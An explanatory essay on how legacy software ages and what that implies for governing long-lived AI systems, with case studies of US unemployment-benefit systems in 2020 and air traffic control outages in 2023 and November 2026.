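# What decades-old legacy software teaches about governing long-lived AI systems

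## What legacy software is and how organisations stop understanding it

A legacy system is software that an organisation still depends on but can no longer easily change, explain or replace. Tax authorities, benefit offices, banks and air traffic control services all run such systems, some of them older than the people who maintain them. Software engineers have studied how programs age for more than fifty years. Their findings are relevant to AI because organisations now build AI models into work they expect to continue for a long time, and legacy software is the longest record of what happens to computer systems after their makers leave.

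Legacy systems are often old, but age does not define them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies to name the three systems that most needed modernising, scored the 69 answers on 16 attributes and picked out the eleven worst. The eleven systems in GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) are 23 to 60 years old, with an average age of about 41. Eight used outdated programming languages, four relied on hardware or software that vendors no longer supported, and seven had known security weaknesses. The systems did not all have the same faults. The oldest, at the Department of Defense, had supported hardware and software, while a 51-year-old system at the Environmental Protection Agency used no outdated language but ran on obsolete hardware. Modernisation is slow, and by February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three of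 ten systems that GAO had singled out in 2019. Federal agencies spend over $100 billion a year on information technology and typically report that about 80% goes on operating and maintaining existing systems, though that share includes healthy systems too.

### COBOL, mainframes and batch processing

COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language) is a programming language for business records such as payrolls, accounts and benefit claims. It dates from 1959, when Mary Hawes of the computer maker Burroughs proposed a common language that would work on different makers' machines. The designers wanted it to resemble ordinary English, so an instruction might read SUBTRACT TAX FROM GROSS-PAY GIVING NET-PAY. Many government and bank systems still use it, and it received much of the blame when US states were late paying unemployment benefits in 2020. Both Treasury systems on GAO's list use COBOL and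 assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, and GAO warns that fewer and fewer people have the skills to support them.

Much of this code runs on mainframes, large central computers built to process very many transactions reliably. Some of the work is interactive. When a customer uses a cash machine, for example, the mainframe has to respond quickly, in some cases within a fraction of a second (IBM, 2010). The rest is batch processing, which runs accumulated transactions together in a fixed sequence, often overnight. IBM's *Mainframe concepts* describes scheduled batches of hundreds or thousands of jobs in a pre-set order, which often have to finish within a "batch window", the hours when few people are using the machine. Understanding such a system includes knowing why the jobs run in that order. A newcomer can work out the reason if one job writes a file that the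 next one reads. But if the order was chosen to suit a tape drive that the organisation scrapped in 1988, the newcomer probably can't work that out and will be reluctant to change it.

### What the makers know and the documents lack

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the understanding in programmers' heads of how the program handles some part of the world. The program text and its documentation, which programmers commonly regard as their product, are secondary. Naur called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, a person who has a theory can do something and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

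Someone who holds the program theory can say what each part of the program text corresponds to in the world and why that part is as it is. When an unforeseen demand arises, they can also see which existing facility it most resembles, and therefore where the change belongs. Naur thought that documents could not convey this second ability even in principle, because seeing such a resemblance is like recognising a face or a tune, which no list of criteria captures.

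His main evidence concerned a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a machine can execute. Group A had written one that worked very well. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and had the annotated program text, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. When group A reviewed the proposed extensions, it found several major cases where group B had not used facilities that the compiler already had and the documents discussed at length. Group B had instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A spotted these problems instantly and could suggest simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but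 many shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

So good documents were of some use to a capable and motivated team, since group B did get its compiler, but they were not enough. In Naur's only other case, a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories, the people best at finding faults relied on years of familiarity with the system and on the annotated program text.

In Naur's terms, a program is alive while a team that holds its theory controls the changes to it, and it dies when that team breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, so its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He called rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible", and advised a new team to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

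That claim goes further than his two cases can support. David Parnas's *Software Aging* (1994) contains a small counterexample. Parnas, a software engineer, asked an undergraduate to document a program that no longer worked and whose author had left the country. The student examined each routine and suggested some changes, and the software ran again. Naur could reply that the student had built a new theory and had not recovered the old one. A new theory may be enough for an owner who only needs the program to work. It is less obviously enough for a benefits agency that has to show that each rule in its program still matches the law. Naur's advice to start afresh runs into the same difficulty. It depends on the new team being able to work out the problem without the old program, but in many legacy systems the program is the fullest surviving record of the rules.

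Documentation can still record what each part does, which parts depend on it, what the designers decided and rejected, and the exceptions that later staff introduced. Parnas wanted designers to write all this down in precise mathematical notation as they worked, and wanted someone responsible for the product's long-term future to review it. In his experience, documents that staff produce after delivery are usually not very accurate. In ordinary practice, he says, maintainers in a hurry skip the update or add a separate memo. When a contract requires documentation, the firm hires a technical writer who does not understand the system, and the maintenance programmers ignore the result.

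### Why nobody can leave a used program alone

This matters mainly because an organisation cannot leave a working program as it is, as Meir Lehman concluded after studying IBM's programming process in 1968 and then the growth of its OS/360 operating system. His laws of software evolution concern programs that mechanise a human or social activity, such as paying benefits. They do not cover programs that have a complete formal specification and are simply correct or incorrect, according to *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a summary of Lehman's 1980 paper of the same name.

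Two of the eight laws in Lehman's *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* (1996) matter most for legacy systems. The law of continuing change holds that people must keep adapting a program they use, or it becomes steadily less satisfactory. Every such program contains assumptions about the world, some of which its makers never noticed making. As the world changes, partly because of the program itself, more of these assumptions become false. Nobody can predict what will happen when the program relies on a false one. The law of increasing complexity holds that a program grows more complex as people change it, unless they work to keep its complexity steady or reduce it. That work competes with new features for the same staff.

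Lehman had little evidence for calling these patterns "laws". He conceded that he had data on about five systems and at best some twenty data points. Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011), in *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, tested the laws statistically on nine open-source programs with 705 releases and 108 years of combined history. The law of continuing change held for all nine. Support for the law of increasing complexity depended on the measure. A standard count of the possible paths through the code rose in every program, but when adjusted for the number of modules, it rose in only three. The test supports the observation that programs in use keep changing, but it cannot show what happens to programs that their owners neglect, because the researchers selected only actively maintained ones.

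Parnas distinguished two causes of software ageing. He called the first "lack of movement", which happens when owners fail to modify a program as needs change. He remarked that a program he wrote in 1960 would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but nobody would use it. He called the second cause "ignorant surgery". People who do not understand the original design change the program, and each change adds an exception to the design rules. After many such changes, the original designers no longer understand the product, and the people who made the changes never did. Owners therefore cannot prevent ageing by forbidding changes or by assigning them to whoever is available. They need people who understand the design to make the changes, and there are fewer of those people every year.

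Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of a 25-person team leaves each year and that everyone is equally likely to go. After 20 years, about 12% of the original members remain (0.9 to the power 20), or three people. After 40 years, close to the average age of the systems on GAO's list, the figure is about 1.5%, so probably none of the 25 are left. Real teams are less regular, since people who joined together tend to retire together and a few stay for a whole career. Still, over the lifetime of a legacy system, the knowledge survives only if those who have it pass it on. Naur thought this required newcomers to work closely with them, much as a music student learns by playing under a teacher's guidance.

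### From technical debt to long-lived AI systems

Some of the damage is deliberate. Technical debt is the extra work that programmers create for later when they take shortcuts in building or changing software. The metaphor comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a short report on a program for managing short-term investments. Ward Cunningham wrote that "shipping first time code is like going into debt". A little debt speeds development if the team promptly repays it by rewriting the code, but until then every minute spent on the imperfect code counts as interest. He had in mind programmers who knew about their shortcuts; each member of his small team had at least a general knowledge of the whole program. In a legacy system, the programmers who took the shortcuts have usually left, and their successors lose time to shortcuts that they could not list.

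In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) applied the metaphor to machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data instead of rules written by a programmer. They argued that these systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and others of their own. A model mixes its inputs together, so altering one can change the influence of all the others, which they called the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle. Other teams may also feed the model's output into their own systems without telling its owners, who can then break those systems even by improving the model. In another example, a model uses both old and new product numbers. A year after the changeover, someone deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, unaware that the model still relies on them for some products.

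The paper reports experience without measurements, and its examples, such as spam filters and advertising, predate today's language models. One observation has held up well. Sculley and colleagues estimated that machine learning code might be at most 5% of a mature system, and most of the rest "glue code" that moves data into and out of the machine learning code.

For that reason, an AI system's age should be judged by the whole system, not just the model. A long-lived AI system is one that an organisation relies on for years, including everything around the model. The organisation may replace the model every year, but the prompts (standing written instructions to the model), the tools the model can call, the thresholds at which the system acts, the data flows and the staff's habits can all last much longer. Sculley and colleagues noted that a threshold set by hand may be wrong once the model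 updates. Imagine a benefits office that investigates every claim that a model scores above 0.8. Three models later, the threshold is still 0.8, the official who chose it has changed jobs, and nobody knows how many false alarms that official was willing to accept.

A successor can at least read the 0.8, and can read old code too. A benefits program might contain this line, invented for illustration: IF WEEKS-PAID > 26 MOVE "N" TO PAY-FLAG. Anyone who knows COBOL can see that the program switches a payment marker to "N" after 26 weeks. The line doesn't show whether the 26 comes from a statute, a court settlement or somebody's mistake. But the rule itself is written in the code, and staff can look for others with patience or with the AI tools that now read old code.

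Model weights, the learned numbers that determine what an AI model does, have no readable source of this kind. The training program and the training data may survive, but neither is a statement of the rules the model learned. Sculley and colleagues point out that machine learning is needed exactly when people cannot effectively write the desired behaviour as software logic without relying on outside data. The engineers who trained a model may have a theory, in Naur's sense, of how they trained it and what it is good for. But they never had a theory of why each weight has its value, so they could not pass one on in a handover.

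Interpretability research, which studies the computation inside trained models, can recover some of what is missing. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced intermediate steps behind individual answers. When they asked one model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could see it form an internal representation of Texas before it produced "Austin". The method had to be applied to one prompt at a time, and it gave them a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The methods of 2025 and 2026 can identify many of the concepts that a model represents and explain some particular behaviours. This is useful to a maintainer, but it reveals much less than a program's source code would.

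## Unemployment benefits on COBOL systems in 2020

Each US state runs its own unemployment insurance, and every state once ran it on COBOL. In *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, Navarrete (2026) counted 22 states that by 2020 had moved their benefit systems to newer languages, such as Java or C#, and 28 that had not. In spring 2020, all the states had to handle record numbers of claims while changing the rules in their software. Old and newer systems can therefore be compared doing the same job under the same pressure, which is rare for legacy software.

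### Record claims and new rules

A person who loses a job files an initial claim with the state. The state checks that the person worked in a job covered by unemployment insurance and sets a weekly benefit based on past earnings. Between 8 March and 4 April 2020, as businesses closed because of Covid-19, initial claims rose from 211,000 a week to about 6 million, according to The Century Foundation, a think tank. The previous record, in data that begin in 1967, was 695,000. Claims stayed above that record for the rest of 2020.

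In late March Congress passed the CARES Act, which changed who could claim unemployment benefits, how long they could claim them and how much they received. *Unemployment Reserve Fund*, a Wisconsin Legislature report by state auditors, describes the Act's three unemployment programmes. One added 13 weeks of benefits. Another paid up to 39 weeks to people outside regular insurance, including the self-employed and gig workers. The third added $600 a week for everyone who qualified for benefits, whether or not regular insurance covered them.

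Even the $600 supplement caused trouble in Connecticut, whose decades-old system could process weekly payments of only three digits. The supplement pushed many payments into four, as PBS's *More states begin to pay additional $600 in unemployment aid* reported in April 2020. Nobody expected a weekly benefit of $1,000 when programmers wrote the system, and Lehman's laws concern this kind of unnoticed assumption. Most other states had begun to pay the supplement by the time of that report, though many had started only that week, almost a month after businesses began to close. The programme for gig workers and the self-employed took longer. In the week ending 16 May, only 34 states and Puerto Rico reported any claimants, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *CARES Act Measures Strengthening Unemployment Insurance Should Continue While Need Remains*.

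Federal regulations direct states to make at least 87% of first benefit payments within 21 days. The Century Foundation calculates that states averaged 89.8% from 2008 to 2019 but only 57% in the third quarter of 2020.

### Wisconsin

Wisconsin's benefit system contained about 8.6 million lines of code, which staff had updated and extended for 50 years. Its database had around 5,000 tables and 3.3 billion rows, going back to the 1970s. When the state later invited bids to replace the system, it said developers had to examine thousands of lines to make a change without introducing errors (Route Fifty, *A 50-year-old Unemployment System (Finally) Nears an Overhaul*, 2021). Claimants could send supporting documents only by post or fax, and staff then typed the contents into what the department's head called a "Nixon-era mainframe computer" (Hamilton Consulting, *Wisconsin unemployment system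 will get yearly checkups after overhaul*).

Governing reported that the state received 8.8 million claims from March 2020 to January 2021, 1.6 million more than in the previous four years combined. That is more than five times the earlier monthly rate. In 2020 the system rejected over 250,000 claims that staff then had to deal with by hand, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years. The unit that handled these claims, Adjustment and Special Programs, grew from 16 people to 140.

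The unit's staff therefore grew almost ninefold, while rejected claims grew by a factor of 2.5 to 5. Navarrete attributes the difference to the new federal programmes, which made each rejected claim more complicated and slower to resolve. In June the state was still processing claims filed in March.

In WisPolitics' *DWD Moving Ahead with Unemployment Insurance IT Modernization Project*, the department that runs the system says the software's age forced it to delay the new federal programmes. The department wanted money for a replacement, so it had a reason to blame the old system, but its account fits the figures. The state could hire people to work around the software much faster than it could change it.

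### Why Congress chose a flat $600

The old systems also influenced the law. Many policymakers would have preferred to raise the replacement rate, the share of a worker's previous earnings that benefits replace, but they knew that state systems were antiquated and that reprogramming them would greatly delay payments. Navarrete's source is Wendell Primus, a senior policy adviser to Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House.

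Republicans gave a similar account, though they disliked the result. During the Senate debate, 47 Republicans voted to cap benefits at a person's previous earnings, but states said they would need six to eight months to set up their systems for the cap, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2020). The supplement expired on 31 July, about four months after the Act passed, so the payments would have ended before the cap was ready.

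Ageing mainframes already calculated a different state benefit for each worker, so the Express Tribune's report at the time that they could not calculate different payments cannot be literally true. The difficulty was in changing the calculation. A flat supplement only requires a program to add the same number to every payment, but a cap requires it to find each person's earlier earnings, convert them to a weekly figure, subtract the state benefit and pay the remainder or $600, whichever is smaller. Programmers then have to check that the new amount doesn't break the code that handles tax, part-time earnings or overpayments.

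Congress chose $600 because, added to the average state benefit, it would replace the average worker's wage. For people who had earned less than average, it usually replaced more than their wage. For example, a worker who had earned $500 a week in a state that replaced half of that would receive $850 with the supplement, or 170% of the old wage. A worker who had earned $1,500 and received a state benefit of $700 would get $1,300, or 87%. Most recipients received more in unemployment benefits than they had earned at work.

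Software was probably not the only reason for the flat sum. RAND's *Is the U.S. Stuck with a Fixed Add-On for Unemployment?* (2020) points out that states differ widely in the benefits they pay and the taxes they charge employers, and that a flat supplement avoided a fight over those differences. Congress had also used a flat supplement of $25 a week in 2009. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Administrative Failures Plague State Unemployment Insurance Programs* says only that the states' limitations "influenced" the decision. But both sides of the dispute gave the same explanation, so the influence was probably strong.

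### What the delays may have cost

Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, tried to measure the economic cost of the old systems. Unemployed people who wait months for benefits have less to spend. If states using COBOL paid benefits more slowly, spending there should have fallen further than in the other 22 states.

Navarrete classified 26 states from news articles, 13 from a list of modernised systems, seven from emails from officials, and the remaining four from other documents. The Bipartisan Policy Center counted only 12 COBOL states, so the classification is open to some doubt. Using the association of state workforce agencies' definition of an antiquated system would reclassify only two states, and the results would still hold.

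The spending data cover about 10% of credit and debit card spending in the United States. For each state and day, they show the change in spending since January 2020, with an adjustment for the season. Navarrete analysed them with a two-way fixed-effects model, which in simplified form is:

change in spending = state effect + day effect + β × (COBOL state after 13 March) + controls + error

The state effect removes constant differences between states. The day effect removes anything that affected all states equally on a given day, such as a national fall in travel. β is how much more spending changed in COBOL states than in other states after the president declared an emergency on 13 March. In an invented example, if spending fell by 5 percentage points in states with newer systems and by 8 in COBOL states, β would be −3.

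β measures the effect of the benefit systems only if spending in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Spending followed a similar path in both groups in the six weeks before the emergency. But COBOL states leaned Democratic, and people there spent more time at home during the pandemic, so they might have cut their spending more than people in other states even if their benefit systems had worked perfectly.

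Without controls, spending fell 4.1 percentage points more in COBOL states. Navarrete then controlled for each state's 2016 Republican vote share, a rough measure of how cautious its people were about the virus and how strict its policies were. The gap shrank to 2.8 points, Navarrete's preferred estimate. Adding Covid cases and deaths and five other state characteristics, including poverty and the generosity of benefits, reduced it to 2.6 points, and adding the unemployment rate reduced it to 2.4. The gap was widest, at 4.4 points, 11 weeks after the declaration.

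The preferred estimate is imprecise: its standard error is 1.3 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.4 points. As a further check, Navarrete assigned the COBOL label to 28 states at random, 1,000 times. Compared with the gaps from those random assignments, the real gap was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the 5% economists usually look for.

Navarrete also examined how long people waited for their first payment. Before the pandemic, fewer than 2.5% of claims in either group took more than 70 days, and COBOL states had the smaller share. After the surge, the share rose by 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states, or by about 4 points more with further controls. The small margin of error may understate the uncertainty, because Navarrete calculated it by grouping the data by month rather than by state, and a state with a backlog in one month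 usually still has one in the next.

So a comparison of long delays in 2019 would have slightly favored the COBOL states. Their weakness appeared only when claims surged and the rules changed. The study cannot separate the effects of the surge from those of the new rules, because the CARES Act passed two weeks after the emergency began.

Newer systems did badly too. In each of the last six months of 2020, more than 15% of claims in both groups took over 70 days. An extra 2.1 points is modest by comparison and seems too small to explain the whole gap in spending. Cards pay for about half of consumer spending, so a gap of 2.8 points in card spending is about 1.4% of the total, if other spending did not change. Navarrete cites an estimate by Ganong and colleagues that the entire $600 supplement raised spending by 2.7%. If the old systems caused the whole gap, they reduced spending in COBOL states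 by about half as much as the supplement raised it.

Navarrete offers several explanations. The delay figures start when a person successfully files a claim, so they exclude the days or weeks people spent trying to file, as well as the people who gave up. And when unemployed people spend less, local businesses earn less and cut their own spending. These effects are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. One calculation implies that 4.5 million people in COBOL states gave up, but the underlying difference disappears when Navarrete controls for how generous each state's benefits were. The pattern across incomes is mixed. Spending fell more in COBOL states among the middle two income quarters, but there was no clear effect among the richest quarter, who were least likely to lose their jobs, or the poorest, whom delays might have been expected to hurt most.

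Navarrete's figure for lost output, at least $40 billion, is a rough calculation that applies the 2.8-point gap to the COBOL states' 2019 spending on things people usually buy by card, for the 121 days when the $600 supplement was available. Earlier drafts gave much larger losses. An early one, whose abstract Slashdot quoted, had a gap of 4.4 points and a loss of $181 billion in 2012 dollars. Navarrete (2024) had the present gap of 2.8 points but a loss of $105 billion in 2019 dollars, because the calculation covered four-fifths of a year. Using 121 days instead would have given about $43 billion, so the shorter period explains nearly all of the later fall. Larson (2026), in *Don't Inhale*, a WIRED column about COBOL, still gives the cost as $105 billion.

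### Was COBOL to blame?

In early April 2020, New Jersey governor Phil Murphy asked at a press conference for volunteers who knew COBOL. "Literally, we have systems that are 40-plus-years-old," Murphy said, as quoted in Communications of the ACM's *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously*. Other states also blamed COBOL.

In *Built to Last* (2020), the historian of technology Hicks argues that states were wrong to blame COBOL for the problems with their unemployment systems. In New Jersey, later investigations traced the errors and slowdowns to the website where people filed claims, which was written in Java. The COBOL system that processed the claims kept working. Scores of COBOL programmers offered to help, but the states did not take up the offer. Ad Hoc, a contractor that builds government websites, likewise says in *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020) that New Jersey ended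 up hiring no COBOL developers, because the real problem was web forms that could not cope with the demand.

Hicks argues that the underlying cause was neglect. States had cut their budgets and laid off the people who maintained these systems, then claimed that programmers with obsolete skills had retired. Hicks adds that COBOL's English-like instructions help later programmers maintain code written in it, and that young people are still learning the language.

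This argument is convincing about New Jersey's website. The state later replaced its online application with one that most people could finish in under 30 minutes, down from an average of three hours. The argument is less convincing about the states in general, because a system that runs reliably can still be hard to change. A COBOL system can process ordinary claims without a fault and still need weeks of work before it can make a four-digit payment.

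The evidence on programmers is also mixed. Hicks mentions that most members of a COBOL programmers' Facebook group are between 25 and 35, but this is weak evidence of whom a state could hire in April 2020. Navarrete reports that states wanted more COBOL programmers than they could find, and that some programmers came out of retirement. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a single programmer maintained Colorado's system before the crisis. A shortage of either skills or money could explain why there was only one.

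Hicks and Navarrete disagree less than they seem to. Navarrete accepts that COBOL can do anything a newer language can, and treats its use as an easily observed sign that a state had not modernised. States that kept COBOL may also have had worse websites, older hardware and fewer automated steps, and the study cannot show which of these caused the harm. If they all result from years of low spending, Navarrete has measured the effect of neglect. The study does not show that anyone would have been paid sooner if states had translated the same rules into Java and changed nothing else.

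COBOL was not randomly distributed among the states, either. California and New Jersey, which have generous benefits, still used it, while Florida and North Carolina, which pay less and for fewer weeks, had replaced it. Navarrete can adjust for such differences only where data on them exist. Adding the vote share alone removed about a third of the original gap, so an unmeasured difference could plausibly remove more.

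The best-known example of a newer system that failed is Florida's online system, CONNECT, which opened in 2013. In spring 2020 it broke down so often that the state began handing out paper application forms. The Century Foundation notes that more modern systems crashed under the volume of claims. Navarrete cites research by Lachowska and colleagues, which found that modernisation alone does not necessarily solve a state's administrative problems.

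The evidence suggests that neglect mattered more than the age of the language. But a system's age still matters, because neglect builds up. Staff had been adding to Wisconsin's system for 50 years, and by 2020 no emergency budget could have made its 8.6 million lines of code easy to change within a few weeks.

### Modernisation since 2020

States had known about these problems since the previous recession. California planned an eleven-year replacement after 2008 and was still choosing a contractor when the pandemic began. In 2017 nearly four in five state agencies described their technology as "barely functional" or in need of improvement.

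In 2021 Congress provided $2 billion through the American Rescue Plan Act to improve unemployment insurance. The Labor Department granted more than $780 million of it to the states and encouraged them to replace their systems piece by piece, because complete replacements had often taken five to ten years or more. States finished 225 of about 600 projects by the end of 2024, and Connecticut retired its mainframe.

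In June 2023 Congress took back half of the $2 billion. On 22 May 2025 the Labor Department, now under the Trump administration, began telling states to return whatever they had not spent. The cancelled grants included $204 million that 18 states and the Virgin Islands could have spent until 2028 on modernising their core systems. Wisconsin Watch (2025) gives two estimates of the total, $400 million from the press and a later $675 million from state agencies. A Century Foundation report calls the decision reckless. Two of its authors ran the modernisation programme at the Labor Department, so they are not neutral, but Wisconsin's records confirm the date and the $675 million.

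Wisconsin lost $29 million and said it would sue. Its experience also suggests that modernising costs more than Navarrete assumes. Navarrete estimates that all 28 COBOL states could modernise for less than $500 million, based on a $16.5 million contract that Wisconsin signed in 2021. But Wisconsin Public Radio reported that year that the state expected to need $90 million. If every state needed that much, the total would be about $2.5 billion, still far below the lowest estimate of the damage.

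Wisconsin still has $80 million from another federal programme, but the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development (2026) reported in April that this will not be enough. It plans to convert its old code into a modern language, but cannot afford to make the converted code ready for use. The Labor Department has raised the possibility of $400,000 per state for identity checks in place of the lost grants. Meanwhile, Wisconsin expects to run out of account numbers for employers within a few years, so developers are lengthening the field that holds them in the old system, according to the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *Project Updates*.

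By the end of 2024, when unemployment was low, states were making 82% of first payments within 21 days. That was much better than in 2020 but still below the federal standard.

The lesson for AI is that a system can work well in normal times and still be hard to change quickly. A benefits agency could measure an AI system's accuracy on routine claims for years without learning how long its staff would need to make the system apply a new law correctly. To find out, it could invent a rule change and time the staff as they implement it on a test copy.

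## Air traffic control: the outages of 2023 and November 2026

State benefit systems in 2020 mostly kept running, but staff could not change them quickly enough. The weakness in air traffic control is that systems can stop suddenly. Three failures since 2023 have each disrupted flights across a whole country for hours, because the safe course is to keep aircraft on the ground when pilots or controllers lack reliable information. Two of the failures began while technicians were working on the system. Every system had a backup, but each backup either shared the fault or helped to spread it.

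### The US pilot-notice system, January 2023

Before take-off, pilots in the United States must check official notices about hazards on their route, such as a closed runway or a broken landing light. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, distributes these notices through a system called NOTAM, which in 2023 stood for Notice to Air Missions. The system failed overnight on 10 January 2023, and the next morning the FAA stopped departures nationwide. Aircraft already in the air landed safely. The FAA lifted the order shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, SmarterTravel reported that day, but airlines still had a backlog to clear.

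The FAA gave its preliminary explanation on 19 January. It kept a live database and a backup, and software copied changes from one to the other to keep them matched. Contractors unintentionally deleted files while trying to correct a mismatch between the two. The damage affected both databases, so the FAA could not recover by switching to the backup.

A synchronised copy protects data against a broken disk or a power cut, but it does little against a bad change, because the synchronisation copies that too. To undo a bad change, staff need an older copy that the live system has not yet overwritten. The FAA told Congress later that month that it had added a one-hour delay before changes reached one of its backup databases. The delay helps only if somebody notices the damage within the hour. The FAA also began to require at least two people, one of them a federal manager, to be present during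 maintenance.

The outage also led the FAA to rate the sustainability of all 138 of its air traffic control systems. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024) reports that the FAA judged 51 systems (37%) unsustainable and another 54 (39%) potentially unsustainable. Of those 105 systems, 58 were critical to the safety and efficiency of US airspace.

Age was only part of the problem. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) also lists unavailable spare parts, growing traffic and a loss of expertise in outdated technology, which happens as the technicians who know it retire. GAO's 2024 report listed the 17 systems of greatest concern, withholding their names for security reasons. Their median age was 30 years and the oldest was 50, but three were only two, six and seven years old, and the two-year-old system had the worst possible rating.

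The FAA expected to finish the projects to replace 13 of these 17 systems between 2030 and 2035, and it had no project for the other four. A large FAA project needs a baseline, which is an agreed cost, schedule and standard of performance against which others can judge it. The 11 projects that GAO checked took an average of four years and seven months just to set one. GAO has since closed five of its seven recommendations, mostly on oversight procedures. In one of the two still open, GAO asked the FAA to tell Congress how it is limiting the risk from critical systems until they are replaced.

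### The UK flight-planning failure, August 2023

NATS is the company that controls aircraft en route over the UK. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the program that processes its flight plans shut itself down. The failure did not involve maintenance or old software. Jeff Halliwell chaired an independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator, which published its final report in November 2024. The review found that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled.

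The flight plan that caused the shutdown was for a trip from Los Angeles to Paris. Navigation points have short codes, and a few codes exist in more than one country. This route passed two points with the code DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and one at Deauville in northern France.

Airlines send their plans to Eurocontrol, the European agency that coordinates air traffic. Eurocontrol adds intermediate points and forwards the result together with the airline's original route. The NATS program then had to extract the part of the flight inside UK airspace, in these steps:

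1. It found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace.
2. It searched the airline's original route for the point where the aircraft would leave. The airline had not listed that point, and did not have to.
3. It therefore tried the points beyond the exit, one after another, until it reached a code that did appear in the original route. That code was DVL, for Deauville.
4. The DVL that it matched in the original route was Devils Lake, which the aircraft would pass hours before it reached the UK.

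The program calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. Its designers had designed it to stop in such a case so that it could not send controllers wrong data. The backup then took over, received the same plan, ran the same code and stopped for the same reason. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

Stopping protected controllers from bad data, but the program could have set aside the one plan it could not interpret, alerted an engineer and continued with the rest. It had processed more than 15 million plans before this one, so its designers had little reason from experience to expect that a single plan could stop the whole program.

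The system held about four hours of flight data in reserve, so passengers did not feel the effects at once. After that, staff would have to enter plans by hand, at roughly 60 an hour instead of as many as 800. NATS therefore had about four hours to prevent serious disruption, but it took about six to restore automatic processing.

Much of the delay had to do with who was available. Engineers on site worked through their standard restart procedures without success. A more senior engineer, on call at home, tried to help remotely, but the system needed a full restart that could only be done on site, and the journey took about an hour and a half. The system's design also made it hard to verify the engineer's password. Nobody asked the manufacturer, Frequentis, for help until more than four hours after the shutdown. Its staff could interpret the detailed software logs, which led them to the flight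 plan responsible.

This software had been in service only since 2018, so age was not the cause. As with much older systems, the people operating it did not fully understand it. A team at the supplier still held what Naur calls the program's theory, but under NATS's procedures, calling that team was a late resort.

### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

The FAA's radar sites, radio stations and control centres exchange data and voice over a network called the FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure (FTI). L3Harris, a defence contractor, has operated it since 2002. Some of the network's equipment uses time-division multiplexing, an older technique that gives each connection a fixed, repeating time slot on a shared line. Modern networks instead split data into packets and send each one when there is room. L3Harris has been replacing copper lines with fibre, and 20-year-old Cisco routers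 with equipment from Juniper, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). Old and new equipment have to work together during the migration.

One of the sites due for a new device was a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports FAA administrator Bryan Bedford's 1 December testimony to a House subcommittee about what happened there. On 21 October an L3Harris technician tried to install the device, could not make it work and suspended the job. The technician tried again on Friday 13 November. The device could not configure itself properly because the main fibre line had a fault, which the technician did not know about. The technician "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said. That started a chain of messages on the backup copper line, and the messages spread through the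 network.

The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and the FAA halted departures as a precaution, according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Hanson (2026) gives more of the FAA's account in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That is 200 to 250 a second, a modest load for modern equipment, but it destabilised the old equipment. Communications and data became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en-route centres, which control aircraft between airports.

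The FAA's early findings suggested that the messages came from El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked both sites. Air traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., four and three-quarter hours after the first signs of trouble. Press reports say the stop lasted "more than four", "nearly five" or "about five" hours. It was the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

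As a precaution, the FAA reconfigured more than 60 other Juniper devices to switch off the function that had caused the flood. It also stopped new installations, as Richardson (2026) reported in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*. Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reported that by 2 December the agency had not publicly announced that installations had resumed.

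Earlier installations had given little warning. L3Harris told lawmakers that it had installed 400 upgraded routers, of which only 69 were operating. The government said that 68 devices similar to the one at El Dorado had caused no problems. But those devices may never have operated with a faulty main line, so their record could not show what would happen at a site that had one.

### Three accounts of the cause

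The government's explanation changed during the investigation. On the night of the failure, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed old, overloaded technology and asked Congress for billions more to replace it, according to ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026). The next day he said the cause was either an error by the contractor or faulty equipment. By 17 November investigators had reproduced what happened at El Dorado but did not know why.

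In testimony on 1 December, Bedford blamed a bad installation and a bad configuration. Bedford also described a "design flaw" that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed until three elements combined at the same moment, as Burke (2026) reported in *L3Harris Technologies*. A day later, Duffy told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and not monitored the network adequately. Duffy accepted that the FAA's oversight had been too weak and said it was hard to recruit people with the necessary skills, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

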